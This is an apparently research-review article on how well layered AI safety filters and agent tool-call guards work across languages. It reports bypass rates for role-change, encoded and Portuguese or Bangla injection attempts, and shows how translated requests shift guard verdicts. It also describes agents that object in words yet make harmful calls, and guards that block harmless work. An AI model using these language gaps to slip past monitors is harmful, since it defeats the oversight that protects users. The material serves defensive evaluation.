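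The same can happen with languages. Suppose the operator in the first invented example can add one of two filters. Within each language, either filter's misses are again independent of the other layers' misses.

| Added filter | Misses in English | Misses in X | Average misses | Joint misses of all three filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in English | 1% | 80% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Fairly good in X | 60% | 20% | 58% | 0.8% |

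Adding the filter that is fairly good in X would reduce joint misses much more, even though it would look far worse on a typical test set. Someone who always writes in X would get past all three filters 13% of the time instead of 51%. Littlewood and Strigini similarly advised, for security in general, that each layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others.

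Extra layers can also block more harmless messages, because a message has to pass all of them. If two filters each wrongly block 20% of harmless messages in X independently, together they block 36%. If they block the same messages, the figure stays at 20%. Correlated errors therefore help ordinary users, even though they let more harmful messages through every layer.

The layers can also interfere with each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 harmless prompts on Vicuna-7B, which refused 8% of them without safeguards. When they tested seven safeguards separately, at least one led to a refusal for 60% of the prompts. With all seven running together, the system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that it had not refused with any single safeguard. On a larger set designed to provoke wrongful refusals, it refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts.

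## Measured bypass rates of complete systems

The most direct way to measure how often a layered system fails is to send harmful requests through the whole system and record what each layer does. Very few published studies have done this in more than one language. Most multilingual research tests a guard or a model on its own. According to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, it remains unclear whether safety failures outside English come from the model, the filters around it, or both.

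### A programming tutor in English and Portuguese

Maiorano's study of the Brazilian programming tutor comes closest to answering that question for one system. Besides its pattern list, text markers and structure check, the tutor has a fourth layer that monitors the whole session and can slow down a student who keeps triggering blocks. That layer stopped nothing in the test because each query was tested separately.

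The test had 111 harmless questions and 369 attempts to extract a finished solution or the tutor's hidden instructions. Maiorano sent every attempt that got past the tutor's own checks to GPT-4.1, which had instructions to teach rather than give solutions. The company hosting the model also ran its own content filter. The counts for each language in this table are calculated from the published rates.

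| | English | Portuguese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 207 | 162 | 369 |
| Passed the tutor's checks | 52 (25.1%) | 119 (73.5%) | 171 (46.3%) |
| Then stopped by the provider's filter | not published | not published | 71 |
| Then refused by the model | not published | not published | 100 |
| Solutions leaked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tutor's checks did far worse in Portuguese, the language its intended users mostly speak. Attempts to give the tutor a new role always passed in Portuguese and never in English. Only disguised text, such as encoded or deliberately misspelled requests, passed more often in English (60% against 42%). Maiorano attributes much of the gap to missing patterns, since about a third of the Portuguese attack wordings had no matching rule. The two sets of attempts are not translations of each other, so their content could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely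 to explain most of it because the checks did worse in Portuguese on five of the six types of attack.

No attempt in either language bypassed the complete system. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The results are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.8% in Portuguese for attempts like these, which is still far below the 73.5% bypass rate.

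It is harder to tell which layers prevented the bypasses. Maiorano lists a 100% bypass rate for a tutor without defences, but this only means that it had no checks to bypass. The defended tutor's checks blocked 198 attempts before they reached the model, GPT-4.1. The model refused every attempt that did reach it, so it might have refused those 198 too, in which case the checks added no safety in this test.

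The later layers could also have had a language gap. Of the 119 Portuguese attempts that reached the provider's filter, at least 48 must have got through to the model, because the filter stopped only 71 attempts in total. At most 100 got through, so the filter let through between 40% and 84% of the Portuguese attempts. For English, the counts are consistent with any rate from 0% to 100%.

A language model helped write the attempts, and no real students took part. Automatic pattern matching graded the tutor's replies and may have missed hints that gave too much away. Portuguese is a widely used language that GPT-4.1 handles well. A low-resource language could have evaded the input checks in a similar way while also making the model behind them less reliable. The model's refusals to do homework also don't show how it would respond to requests about weapons or fraud.

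### Other filters on the same attempts

Maiorano ran two other filters on the same queries. Prompt Guard is Meta's small classifier for detecting jailbreaks. NeMo Guardrails is Nvidia's software for adding checks to a chatbot, and in this test it used GPT-4.1 to judge each message.

| Filter | Attempts passed | Harmless questions blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor's own checks | 46.3% | 0% | 2.5 milliseconds |
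| Prompt Guard, default threshold | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 milliseconds |
| Prompt Guard, slightly higher threshold | 40.7% | 0% | 74 milliseconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0% | 16.2% | 1.5 seconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.4% | 0% | about 1.7 seconds |

Maiorano prefers the tutor's own checks for live teaching because they are fast and blocked no harmless questions, but the case for them looks weak on these numbers. With a slightly higher threshold, Prompt Guard also blocked no harmless questions and caught more attempts, and few students would notice an extra 74 milliseconds while waiting for a language model to answer. The permissive version of NeMo Guardrails did much better still, though it adds a noticeable wait and a charge for every query. These settings may look a little better than they are because Maiorano compared them on the test questions themselves. Blocking none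 of only 111 harmless questions is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 2.7%.

None of these results are broken down by language, but the totals for NeMo Guardrails show that any gap between languages must be small. The balanced version stopped every attempt, including all 162 in Portuguese. The permissive version let nine through. Even if all nine were in Portuguese, its bypass rate in that language would be 5.6%, compared with 73.5% for the tutor's checks. Using a judge that could process Portuguese therefore nearly eliminated the problem. The effect on honest students is less clear, because the 18 harmless questions that the balanced version blocked could have been mostly in one language.

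### Hidden instructions in English and Bangla

An attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page that a model reads on the user's behalf. In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) tested a defence against such instructions in English and Bangla. They inserted attacks into emails, tables, code and other documents, used machine translation for the Bangla versions, and gave the documents to seven open models.

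The detector combines a small language model with statistics on short runs of characters. When it flags a document, the system adds a warning in both languages to the model's instructions and passes the document on rather than blocking it. A panel of language models then votes on whether the attack succeeded. The table gives attack success rates without and with the defence.

| Model | English, without | English, with | Bangla, without | Bangla, with |
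|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.1% | 10.7% | 45.0% | 32.7% |
| BanglaLLaMA-3-8B | 41.1% | 24.9% | 26.0% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.7% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| TigerLLM-9B | 30.1% | 26.7% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7% | 23.7% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.1% | 17.3% | 28.1% | 17.3% |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 18.7% | 17.2% | 23.0% | 16.3% |
| Average | 31.1% | 21.2% | 26.0% | 20.2% |

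The defence prevented about a third of otherwise successful attacks in English and a little over a fifth in Bangla. It made no difference for TigerLLM in Bangla. These gains are modest for a detector that flagged 89% of the attacks in its own test, probably because flagged documents still reach the model. If the system had removed flagged documents, and the attacks it missed worked as often as the rest, success in English would have fallen to about 3%. But the published figures imply that the detector also flagged about 11% of harmless documents, so users would have lost those too.

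On average, the warning barely affected harmless tasks, of which the models completed 53.5% properly without it and 53.4% with it. When a document contained an attack, the share of cases in which the model both resisted it and finished the user's task rose from 16% to 19%. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception. It had the largest fall in successful attacks, but its share of cases with both outcomes dropped from 19% to 2% because it had mostly stopped doing the user's task. Muhtadi and Tazwar pool the results for the two languages, so these figures don't show whether Bangla users lost more.

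To compare languages, they use a parity score,

P = 1 − |m₁ − m₂|,

where m₁ and m₂ are the results in English and Bangla on some measure. A score of 1 means that the results are equal, which, as they point out, includes equally bad. Their own detector tests contain an example. One detector trained only on English flagged practically every document in both languages, harmless or not, and its parity was 0.998.

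The parity score can also fall when safety improves, so a developer who aimed for parity alone could switch off a useful defence. With the defence, fewer attacks succeeded against Qwen3.5-9B in both languages, but its parity dropped from 0.91 to 0.78 because English improved more.

The training and test attacks belonged to different categories but came from the same collection of templates. Real attackers can rephrase, so the detector would probably catch fewer of their attacks. Machine-translated Bangla may also be easier to spot than human-written Bangla.

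### An English list in front of three models

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, put a different kind of input filter in front of three older models, including GPT-3.5. Their filter holds a list of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts. A multilingual model turns each incoming message x into a row of numbers f(x), and the filter computes

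s(x) = max f(x) · c,

the greatest similarity between the message and any prompt c on the list. It blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold. Since the multilingual model gives similar numbers to a sentence and its translation, an English list can in principle catch an attack in Russian, Chinese or Arabic, the other languages in the test.

Averaged over models and languages, the filter cut successful attacks by 96% on a test set drawn from the same dataset as the list, and by 50%, 44% and 19% on three others. The 19% was on the most varied set, which is probably closer to what a public chatbot receives.

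Even the 96% figure warrants caution. With a limit of 1% on wrongly blocked harmless prompts, the filter caught only 26% of the English attacks in that set, and fewer in translation. A looser threshold is the more plausible explanation for the 96%, because under the 1% limit the filter could have prevented nearly all the successful attacks only if they happened to be among those it caught, which would be a remarkable coincidence. In another test with the full list, the filter caught 98% of the English attacks but wrongly flagged 80% of the harmless prompts.

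On the set where the filter worked best at the strict limit, it caught 92% of attacks in English and between 79% and 88% in translation. On the most varied set, it caught no more than about 6% in any language, including English, so the main weakness there was the filter itself.

*Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports far better results for a guard tested with four models in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi. The detection rate was above 96% and the false positive rate was below 2.1% for every combination of model and language. The paper also reports 99.98% accuracy on another collection. Scores this close to perfect often mean that the test prompts resemble the training data. Detection rates alone also don't show how the models responded to the prompts the guard missed.

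### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI safety institutes from several countries have jointly run much larger multilingual tests, but on models with few or no filters around them. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, they tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Human graders found an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English.

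Despite higher averages, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to jailbreak prompts only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, however, the models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in the best other language. Acceptable answers had to be relevant as well as safe, so these rates don't measure safety alone.

The institutes compared the human grades with those of an automatic judge, a third language model. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer. Errors of this size could hide a 10-point gap between languages or create a false one.

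*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the institutes' next exercise, which tested two AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The institutes kept other safeguards to a minimum to expose the models' own weaknesses. Depending on the language, human graders passed 33% to 57% of the first agent's runs and 14% to 35% of the second's. English did slightly better overall, but only because of the first agent, and no language was consistently safer or less safe across types of task.

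These pass rates mix safety with competence, because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to complete one. With 156 tasks per language, chance alone could move a rate by up to about 8 points either way. The two automatic judges disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of runs, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders, so automatic grading alone would have made Mandarin look worse relative to the other languages than it was.

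These exercises are valuable for their grading by native speakers, but they can't show whether a filter would have caught the models' errors. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the same network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automatic grades against human ones but doesn't cover adversarial tests of safeguards.

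### The MLCommons benchmark

In October 2026, the industry and research consortium MLCommons published a large jailbreak test that does not vary the language of the requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. The models ran without separate filters, although Maple and colleagues say the method would also work on a complete system.

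The paired design would suit a language test well, because testers could replace the jailbreak techniques with translation and measure how much each system's safety changes on the same requests. They would need a better judge, though. On a human-graded sample, the automatic judge accepted 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The second rate cannot apply to the main results, because it would give even a perfectly safe model a reported unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and the reported rates are 11.1% and 18.7%. The judge's accuracy must therefore vary a great deal with the responses it receives, and it could easily vary with their language too.

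### What an adequate test reports

A good test uses the same harmful requests in every language, with native speakers checking that the translations keep their meaning. The tester can then count the requests that succeed only in English and those that succeed only in the other language, so a harder set of requests in one language can't create a false gap. Translation quality can affect the measured gap even when the gap is large. Nawal and colleagues found that models fetched a web page for harmful requests more often in Igbo than in English, by 27.5 percentage points on all translations and 23.3 on those that passed the strictest check. The test also needs matched harmless requests to measure false positives in each language.

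For each request, the tester should record which layer stopped it. Combining the layers' separate averages with the joint-miss formula is no substitute, since the filters' misses may be correlated. A single total can also be badly misleading. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a problem-solving benchmark that doesn't test languages, reports that a provider's filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts to give its problems to Claude Fable 5.1, which scored at least 0.91 out of 1 on the 14 that got through. Counting blocked problems as wrong answers would have made the model seem unable to solve almost any of them. In a safety test, the same mistake would count the filter's blocks as the model's refusals.

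The rate for a single stage can even suggest that the wrong language is safer. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, one commercial model fetched a harmful page for 39.5% of the English requests, and 73.5% of its answers after doing so were harmful. In one lower-resource language, it fetched the page every time, and 48.5% of its answers were harmful. The answer rate alone makes the model look safer in that language, but multiplying the two rates gives a harmful result for about 29% of requests in English and 48.5% in the other language.

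The bypass rate also depends on which attacks are counted in the denominator. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed without a filter. A new filter blocks 60 attacks, including 5 that would have succeeded, so 15 of the remaining 40 succeed. The success rate rises from 20% of all attacks to 37.5% of those that pass the filter, even though the filter stopped a quarter of the attacks that would have succeeded. Alanova and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the absolute number of successful attacks.

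Testers should vary the languages of the request and the answer separately, to cover the whole grid of language pairs and not just its diagonal. Ten languages make 100 pairs, and 100 requests for each pair make 10,000 runs. That is manageable for a machine but expensive for human graders, who can check a sample from each answer language and estimate the automatic judge's errors. If the judge flags a share R of harmful answers and a share F of harmless ones, and reports a harmful rate of o, the true rate is

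a = (o − F) / (R − F).

Suppose an automatic judge labels 10% of answers harmful in each of two languages and catches 90% of harmful answers in both. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers in one language and 8% in the other, the true rates of harmful answers are about 9.1% and 2.4%. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to validate automatic judges in each language and to report results by language and script instead of as one overall score.

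The overall score is an especially poor measure of the risk from an attacker, who can choose the language. For another commercial model tested by Nawal and colleagues, multiplying the rates for the two stages gives a harmful result for about 9% of requests in English, an average of 30% in six other languages, and 62% in the worst of the six. Reporting only the average would understate the risk from a determined attacker by about half.

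When a system is tested in many languages, the worst result is partly bad luck. If the true attack success rate is 5% in each of 20 languages, and each is tested with 50 requests, there is a 54% chance that at least one language will have a measured rate of 12% or more. Testers should therefore retest the worst language with new requests before publishing its rate.

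## Guards on AI agents and the language of the user's request

An AI agent can delete a file or send money before it writes an answer, so a filter on its answers may act too late. A step-level guard approves or blocks each tool call before the agent makes it. The guard usually reads the user's request along with the proposed call, and translating the request can change its verdict even when the call stays the same. The measured changes are mostly small, but they tend to be larger for small guards and for languages with less available text.

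### What a step-level guard reads

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, define the guard's job as computing a verdict

y = f(u, H, a, T),

where u is the user's request, H is the history of the agent's earlier actions and their results, a is the tool call it proposes next, and T describes the available tools. The history often includes notes in which the agent reasons about its task.

A guard uses the user's request to judge whether the agent's actions are appropriate. A bank transfer is fine if the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but not if the user asked for a hotel recommendation. The guard therefore normally trusts the request, unlike web pages and emails, which may contain hidden instructions. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) requires every tool call to serve something the user asked for. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks,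 this guard cut the success rate of one common attack on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 2.1%.

Ordinary content guards are a poor substitute for guards trained to check tool calls. On 1,220 labelled steps from AgentDojo, Mou and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 1.7% of unsafe tool calls, while their specially trained TS-Guard caught 89.5%. The agent's words can also be misleading. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests and a set of tools. In 8.6% of the cases with a substantive tool call, the model refused or objected in its text but made a harmful call anyway.

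Step-level guards are now in wide use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company turned one on by default in August for several subscription plans of its programming agent. In the company's tests, the guard blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid human testers blocked 14%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar guard at OpenAI that may approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. Neither company breaks down its guard's results by the language of the request.

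Anthropic's guard sees only the user's messages and the tool calls, so the agent's arguments can't influence its decisions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when the company also removed the user's messages, the guard missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### Translating only the request

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested whether the language of the user's request affects a guard's verdict. Their test, LinguaGuardBench, uses the same 1,220 steps in every language, 868 safe and 352 unsafe. The steps come from 589 recorded agent runs, which share only 58 user instructions. The researchers translated these instructions into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left every tool call, tool result, agent note and label unchanged. The translations had to keep details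 such as amounts, dates and file names.

Because the action stays the same, it can't explain a change in the guard's verdict. The change could still be noise, since a guard may judge the same input differently on different runs. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe checking a guard at the software company Cursor for this inconsistency, such as allowing the same case six times and blocking it four times.

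Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore ran the guards hosted by cloud services three times on each step. They ran the guards they hosted themselves once, with settings that always choose the most probable next token. They also gave every guard a placebo, the original English instruction with a space added at the end and any double spaces reduced to single ones. Their main measure is

adjusted change = share of verdicts changed by translation − share changed by the placebo.

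TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts in Turkish and 4.5% with the placebo, an adjusted change of 4.8 percentage points. Another guard, GLM 5.2, changed 6.5% in Turkish and 6.1% with the placebo, so almost all of its changes were noise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% with the placebo. A usage limit stopped its runs before it reached the translations.

To test whether a guard reacts to the new language or just to new words, which the placebo doesn't show, the researchers used six English rewordings of each instruction: one with typing errors, one by a person and four by a language model in different styles. If new wording were enough to change a guard's verdicts, the rewordings should have about as much effect as the translations. The table gives results for eight of the guards, averaged over all the rewordings or translations each received.

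| Guard | Changed by the placebo | Adjusted change, English rewordings | Adjusted change, translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent, 7 billion parameters | 1.6% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion | 2.4% | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 4 billion | 3.8% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| TS-Guard, 7.6 billion | 4.5% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Safiron, 8 billion | 0.4% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30 billion | 4.2% | 0.5 | 2.2 |
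| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every guard that changed noticeably changed more when the request was translated than when it was reworded in English. Wording still matters for some of them, since rewording had nearly half as large an effect on ShieldAgent as translation did.

### Smaller guards and rarer languages

The study covers 19 guards, including one control that did not receive the request. Nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters gave usable results in all five languages. These are their average adjusted changes, in percentage points.

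| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four guards built for agents | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The effect is larger for rarer languages, but five languages are too few to establish why. Amharic is the only one of the five not written in Latin letters, so its script may contribute to the effect along with the shortage of Amharic text. No one on the team reads Swahili or Amharic. Two language models checked those translations, and the researchers had to correct four of the 58 Amharic translations.

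As a group, the guards built for agents (ShieldAgent, AgentDoG, TS-Guard and Safiron) changed their verdicts most. Their developers trained and tested them mainly in English, which could explain this. But each guard used its developers' own prompt, while the general models shared a different one, so the prompts may explain part of the difference.

A changed verdict isn't necessarily a worse one, either. ShieldAgent wrongly blocked 43.8% of harmless steps in English and only 36.2% in German, with no significant loss of recall. (It judges the whole run so far, as AgentDoG and Safiron do, so these error rates for single steps are only a rough guide.)

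### Missed attacks and blocked work

Demirkiran and Ernstberger report results for 77 combinations of guard and language, leaving out the control and a very small model that blocked almost nothing. Recall or the false positive rate changed significantly in 39 of them, whereas chance alone should produce about eight. The true number is probably lower because the calculation overstates the certainty of the results. It treats the 589 runs as independent, although they share 58 instructions.

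Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had significant losses of recall. The largest loss was in the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano, which caught 54.0% of the 352 unsafe steps in English and 46.6% in Amharic, a difference of about 26 steps.

Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps instead. Nemotron 3.5, with 30 billion, wrongly blocked 33.8% of the 868 safe steps in English and 5.0 points more in Amharic, or about 43 more steps. But the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 blocked slightly fewer harmless steps in most languages, and TS-Guard blocked more in three languages despite being small.

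Size may not explain the lost recall. The guards that lost recall all caught less than 90% of unsafe steps in English, while every guard with 12 billion parameters or more caught over 90%. Small guards with high English recall lost little of it in other languages. AgentDoG, with 4 billion parameters, caught every unsafe step in every language, but it also blocked about two-thirds of the harmless ones. A guard that blocks so readily is unlikely to lose much recall, whatever its size.

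### Guards that hardly use the request

The strongest commercial models' performance barely changed across languages. Claude Sonnet 5 had no significant shift in recall or false positives in German, French or Turkish, and GLM 5.2's only significant shift was a 1.1-point fall in false positives in French. Neither was tested in Swahili or Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested in all five languages, and its verdicts stayed practically identical.

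The control, in which Gemini ran without the user's request, explains its result. For the original English instructions, all 3,660 verdicts matched those Gemini gave with the request included, so it evidently judged these steps from the history and the proposed call. The history seldom contains the instruction word for word, but in about 60% of steps it repeats most of the instruction's important words.

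If a guard doesn't use the request, an attacker can't exploit the request's language. But the test then can't measure how reliably Gemini would interpret an Amharic request when its decision depended on one. The request matters much more in Anthropic's system, where the guard sees neither the agent's notes nor the tool results. Gemini's stability is therefore weak evidence about that system, and the study has no other evidence on how the strongest commercial models handle low-resource languages.

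### The hotel request

The average change can be small even when the change for a single instruction is very large. One of the 58 instructions asked for the highest-rated hotel in Paris, with a further condition in case of a tie. TS-Guard blocked 12% of this instruction's 26 steps when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish.

TS-Guard went from blocking three of the 26 steps to blocking 24. Those 21 changes make up nearly a fifth of all the verdicts it changed in Turkish, although the instruction accounts for only 2% of the steps. A Turkish speaker making this request would find the agent almost unusable, while many Turkish speakers making other requests would notice no difference.

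Long instructions that list several tasks caused trouble for several guards. On one such instruction, the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 blocked 62% of steps in English and 97% in Turkish. Switching from English can also lower the block rate. For an instruction about a Facebook security code, TS-Guard blocked 92% of steps in English but only 33% in Swahili.

Each instruction had only one translation per language, so the cause could be Turkish in general or something about that Turkish sentence. Testing several Turkish translations of the hotel request would help show which. The study cost about $1,460 in computing, so guard developers could easily afford such tests.

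### Why a translated request might change a verdict

Demirkiran and Ernstberger predicted that translation would matter most where the history did not restate the request, because the guard would then have to rely on the request itself. They found the opposite for some guards, including TS-Guard, whose adjusted change was 4.1 points on steps where the history restated the request and 2.4 points on the others. They suggest that these guards react to the mismatch between a request in Turkish, for example, and agent notes that describe the same task in English. A guard that looks for signs that someone has diverted the agent could plausibly mistake this mismatch for one.

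The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit every guard. AgentDoG's adjusted change was 2.4 points where the history restated the request and 7.2 where it didn't, which is the pattern they had originally predicted. For guards like this, they suggest that a request looks suspicious simply because it is in a foreign language. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they could account for almost any result.

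The English rewordings also cast doubt on the idea that a language mismatch causes the gap between the two kinds of step. For TS-Guard, the gap was 1.7 points under translation and 1.9 points under rewording, whereas a mismatch should have made it larger under translation. Steps that restate the request also tend to come later in a run, and verdicts on them were already less stable with the placebo. Translating the agent's notes along with the request would test the idea more directly.

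Studies of language models as graders also give mixed support. In *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether programming agents had met their requirements. With everything in Hindi, GPT-4o judged that the agents had met 42.8% of the requirements. When the grading instructions were in English and the requirements stayed in Hindi, the figure fell to 23.2%. The same switch made almost no difference in Arabic.

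Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, gave models the same conversations with grading rules in Korean or English. Depending on the model, between 8% and 21% of verdicts changed with the language of the rules. On Korean conversations, models from different companies agreed with each other more when the rules were in English, so mixing languages doesn't always make verdicts less consistent.

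### From a changed verdict to a harmful action

Demirkiran and Ernstberger executed no tool calls, so their results are not attack success rates. For an attack to succeed, the agent also has to propose the harmful call, and the call has to work. They also kept the agent's notes in English, whereas a real agent might reason in the user's language. AgentDojo tests agents against hidden instructions, so the results are weak evidence about users who make harmful requests themselves. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page normally can't choose the language of the user's request, but could pick a website whose visitors mostly write in Amharic.

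When the user's own request is harmful, its language can also affect whether the agent acts. Nawal and colleagues found that ten models fetched a web page for an average of 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages. Four commercial models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so the increase was not simply due to a greater willingness to use tools.

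Bonás and colleagues also found that, when instructed to act ethically, 14 of the 30 models they tested took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English. Four did so less often, and 12 had equal rates. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took harmful actions for 1.2% of requests in English and 40.2% in Hindi.

A small loss of recall matters more when the agent proposes more harmful actions. Suppose an agent proposes harmful actions for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo, and a guard misses 10% of those actions in English and 13% in Igbo. Harmful actions would then get through for 3.9% of harmful requests in English and 9.5% in Igbo. Most of this increase would come from the agent, since the Igbo figure would still be 7.3% if the guard missed only 10% in both languages.

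## Identifying the language and deciding what to let through

An operator who knows which languages a guard classifies poorly can check each message's language before relying on the guard's verdict. A language gate automates this check and blocks, translates or reroutes any message whose language isn't on an allowed list. Identifying a language is much easier than recognising harm, but chat messages are often too short, or mix languages too much, for it to work reliably. Most messages in unsupported languages are harmless, so how the gate handles them matters as much as how accurately it identifies languages.

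### From letters to a language label

Many identifiers use fastText, a small and fast type of text classifier. As Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenLID-v3*, it uses both whole words and character n-grams, which are short runs of letters such as "ção" or "sch". Training gives each word and n-gram its own row of numbers, and adding these rows together produces a single row, h, for the whole text. The classifier then computes a score for every language k that it covers,

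zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ,

and converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a classifier covers only Portuguese, Spanish and English, and gives a message scores of 3, 1 and 0 for those languages. These scores convert to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier labels the message Portuguese. A gate can also set a threshold, such as 50%, and treat the language as unknown if no probability reaches it.

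The probabilities always add to 100%, so they depend only on the differences between the scores. If the scores were −7, −9 and −10, the text would fit all three languages far worse, but Portuguese would still get 84%. A message in Galician, a close relative of Portuguese that this classifier doesn't cover, could therefore be labeled Portuguese with high confidence and pass the threshold.

Fedorova and colleagues ran into this problem with OpenLID-v2, an identifier for about 200 languages that had sorted a large collection of web pages. Even with a 50% threshold, some labels, including the one for Ligurian, a regional language of Italy, became what they call trash bins for program code, garbled characters and languages the tool didn't cover. Version 3 has a separate "not a language" label for code and garbled text, but it can still mislabel a real language outside its list.

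*Open-Set Language Identification* (2017) tried a different design, training a separate model for each language on text in that language alone. Each model accepts or rejects a new text, and if all of them reject it, its language is labelled unknown. In a test with ten languages, the models accepted almost nothing they should have rejected and recognised 98% of the texts in their own languages. The test was small, though, and the missed 2% would inconvenience people writing in supported languages if the models were used as a gate.

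### Accuracy on clean text and on web text

GlotLID has the widest coverage of the identifiers in recent comparisons, with labels for more than 2,000 languages, while OpenLID-v3 has 194. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) built *CommonLID* to test how well such tools handle ordinary web text. It contains 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, labeled by volunteers, mostly native speakers. The team tested eight identifiers on it and on older collections, including FLORES+, which consists of clean, professionally translated sentences. The table shows average F1 scores for five of the identifiers.

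| Identifier | Clean text, languages it covers | Web text, languages it covers | Web text, all 109 varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| fastText model from Meta's NLLB project | 92.2 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 34.3 |

Every identifier did worse on web text. CLD2's lead in the third column doesn't make it the best choice, because it covers only 68 of the varieties, while GlotLID covers 96. On 76 languages that both cover, with all test collections combined, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 84.7.

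These scores could be too high or too low for chat messages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used three existing identifiers to find the web pages, so text that none of them recognised was unlikely to be included. They also removed lines with fewer than ten characters. For many rare languages, GlotLID was trained mostly on Bible translations, which have little in common with a question to a chatbot. But a gate doesn't need to identify the exact language. Confusing Croatian with Bosnian lowers the F1 score but is harmless if both are on the allowed list or both are off it.

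Asking a general language model to name the language is no improvement. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to GlotLID in the 76 common languages (91.8 against 93.5) but fell far behind in African languages (66.6 against 90.6). Mukherjee and colleagues also found that newer models claimed to write languages they couldn't reliably identify. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but a specialised identifier still takes far less computation. According to NVIDIA's *Content Safety* documentation, its identifier adds about 12 microseconds to each request.

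### Where identifiers make mistakes

Language identifiers are less accurate on short messages because they have less text to analyze. F5's *Language Identification*, the documentation for a gate that covers 20 languages, lists an accuracy of about 76% for texts of one to five tokens, 96% for six to ten, and 99% for eleven or more. Many chat messages, such as "yes, please", fall into the shortest group.

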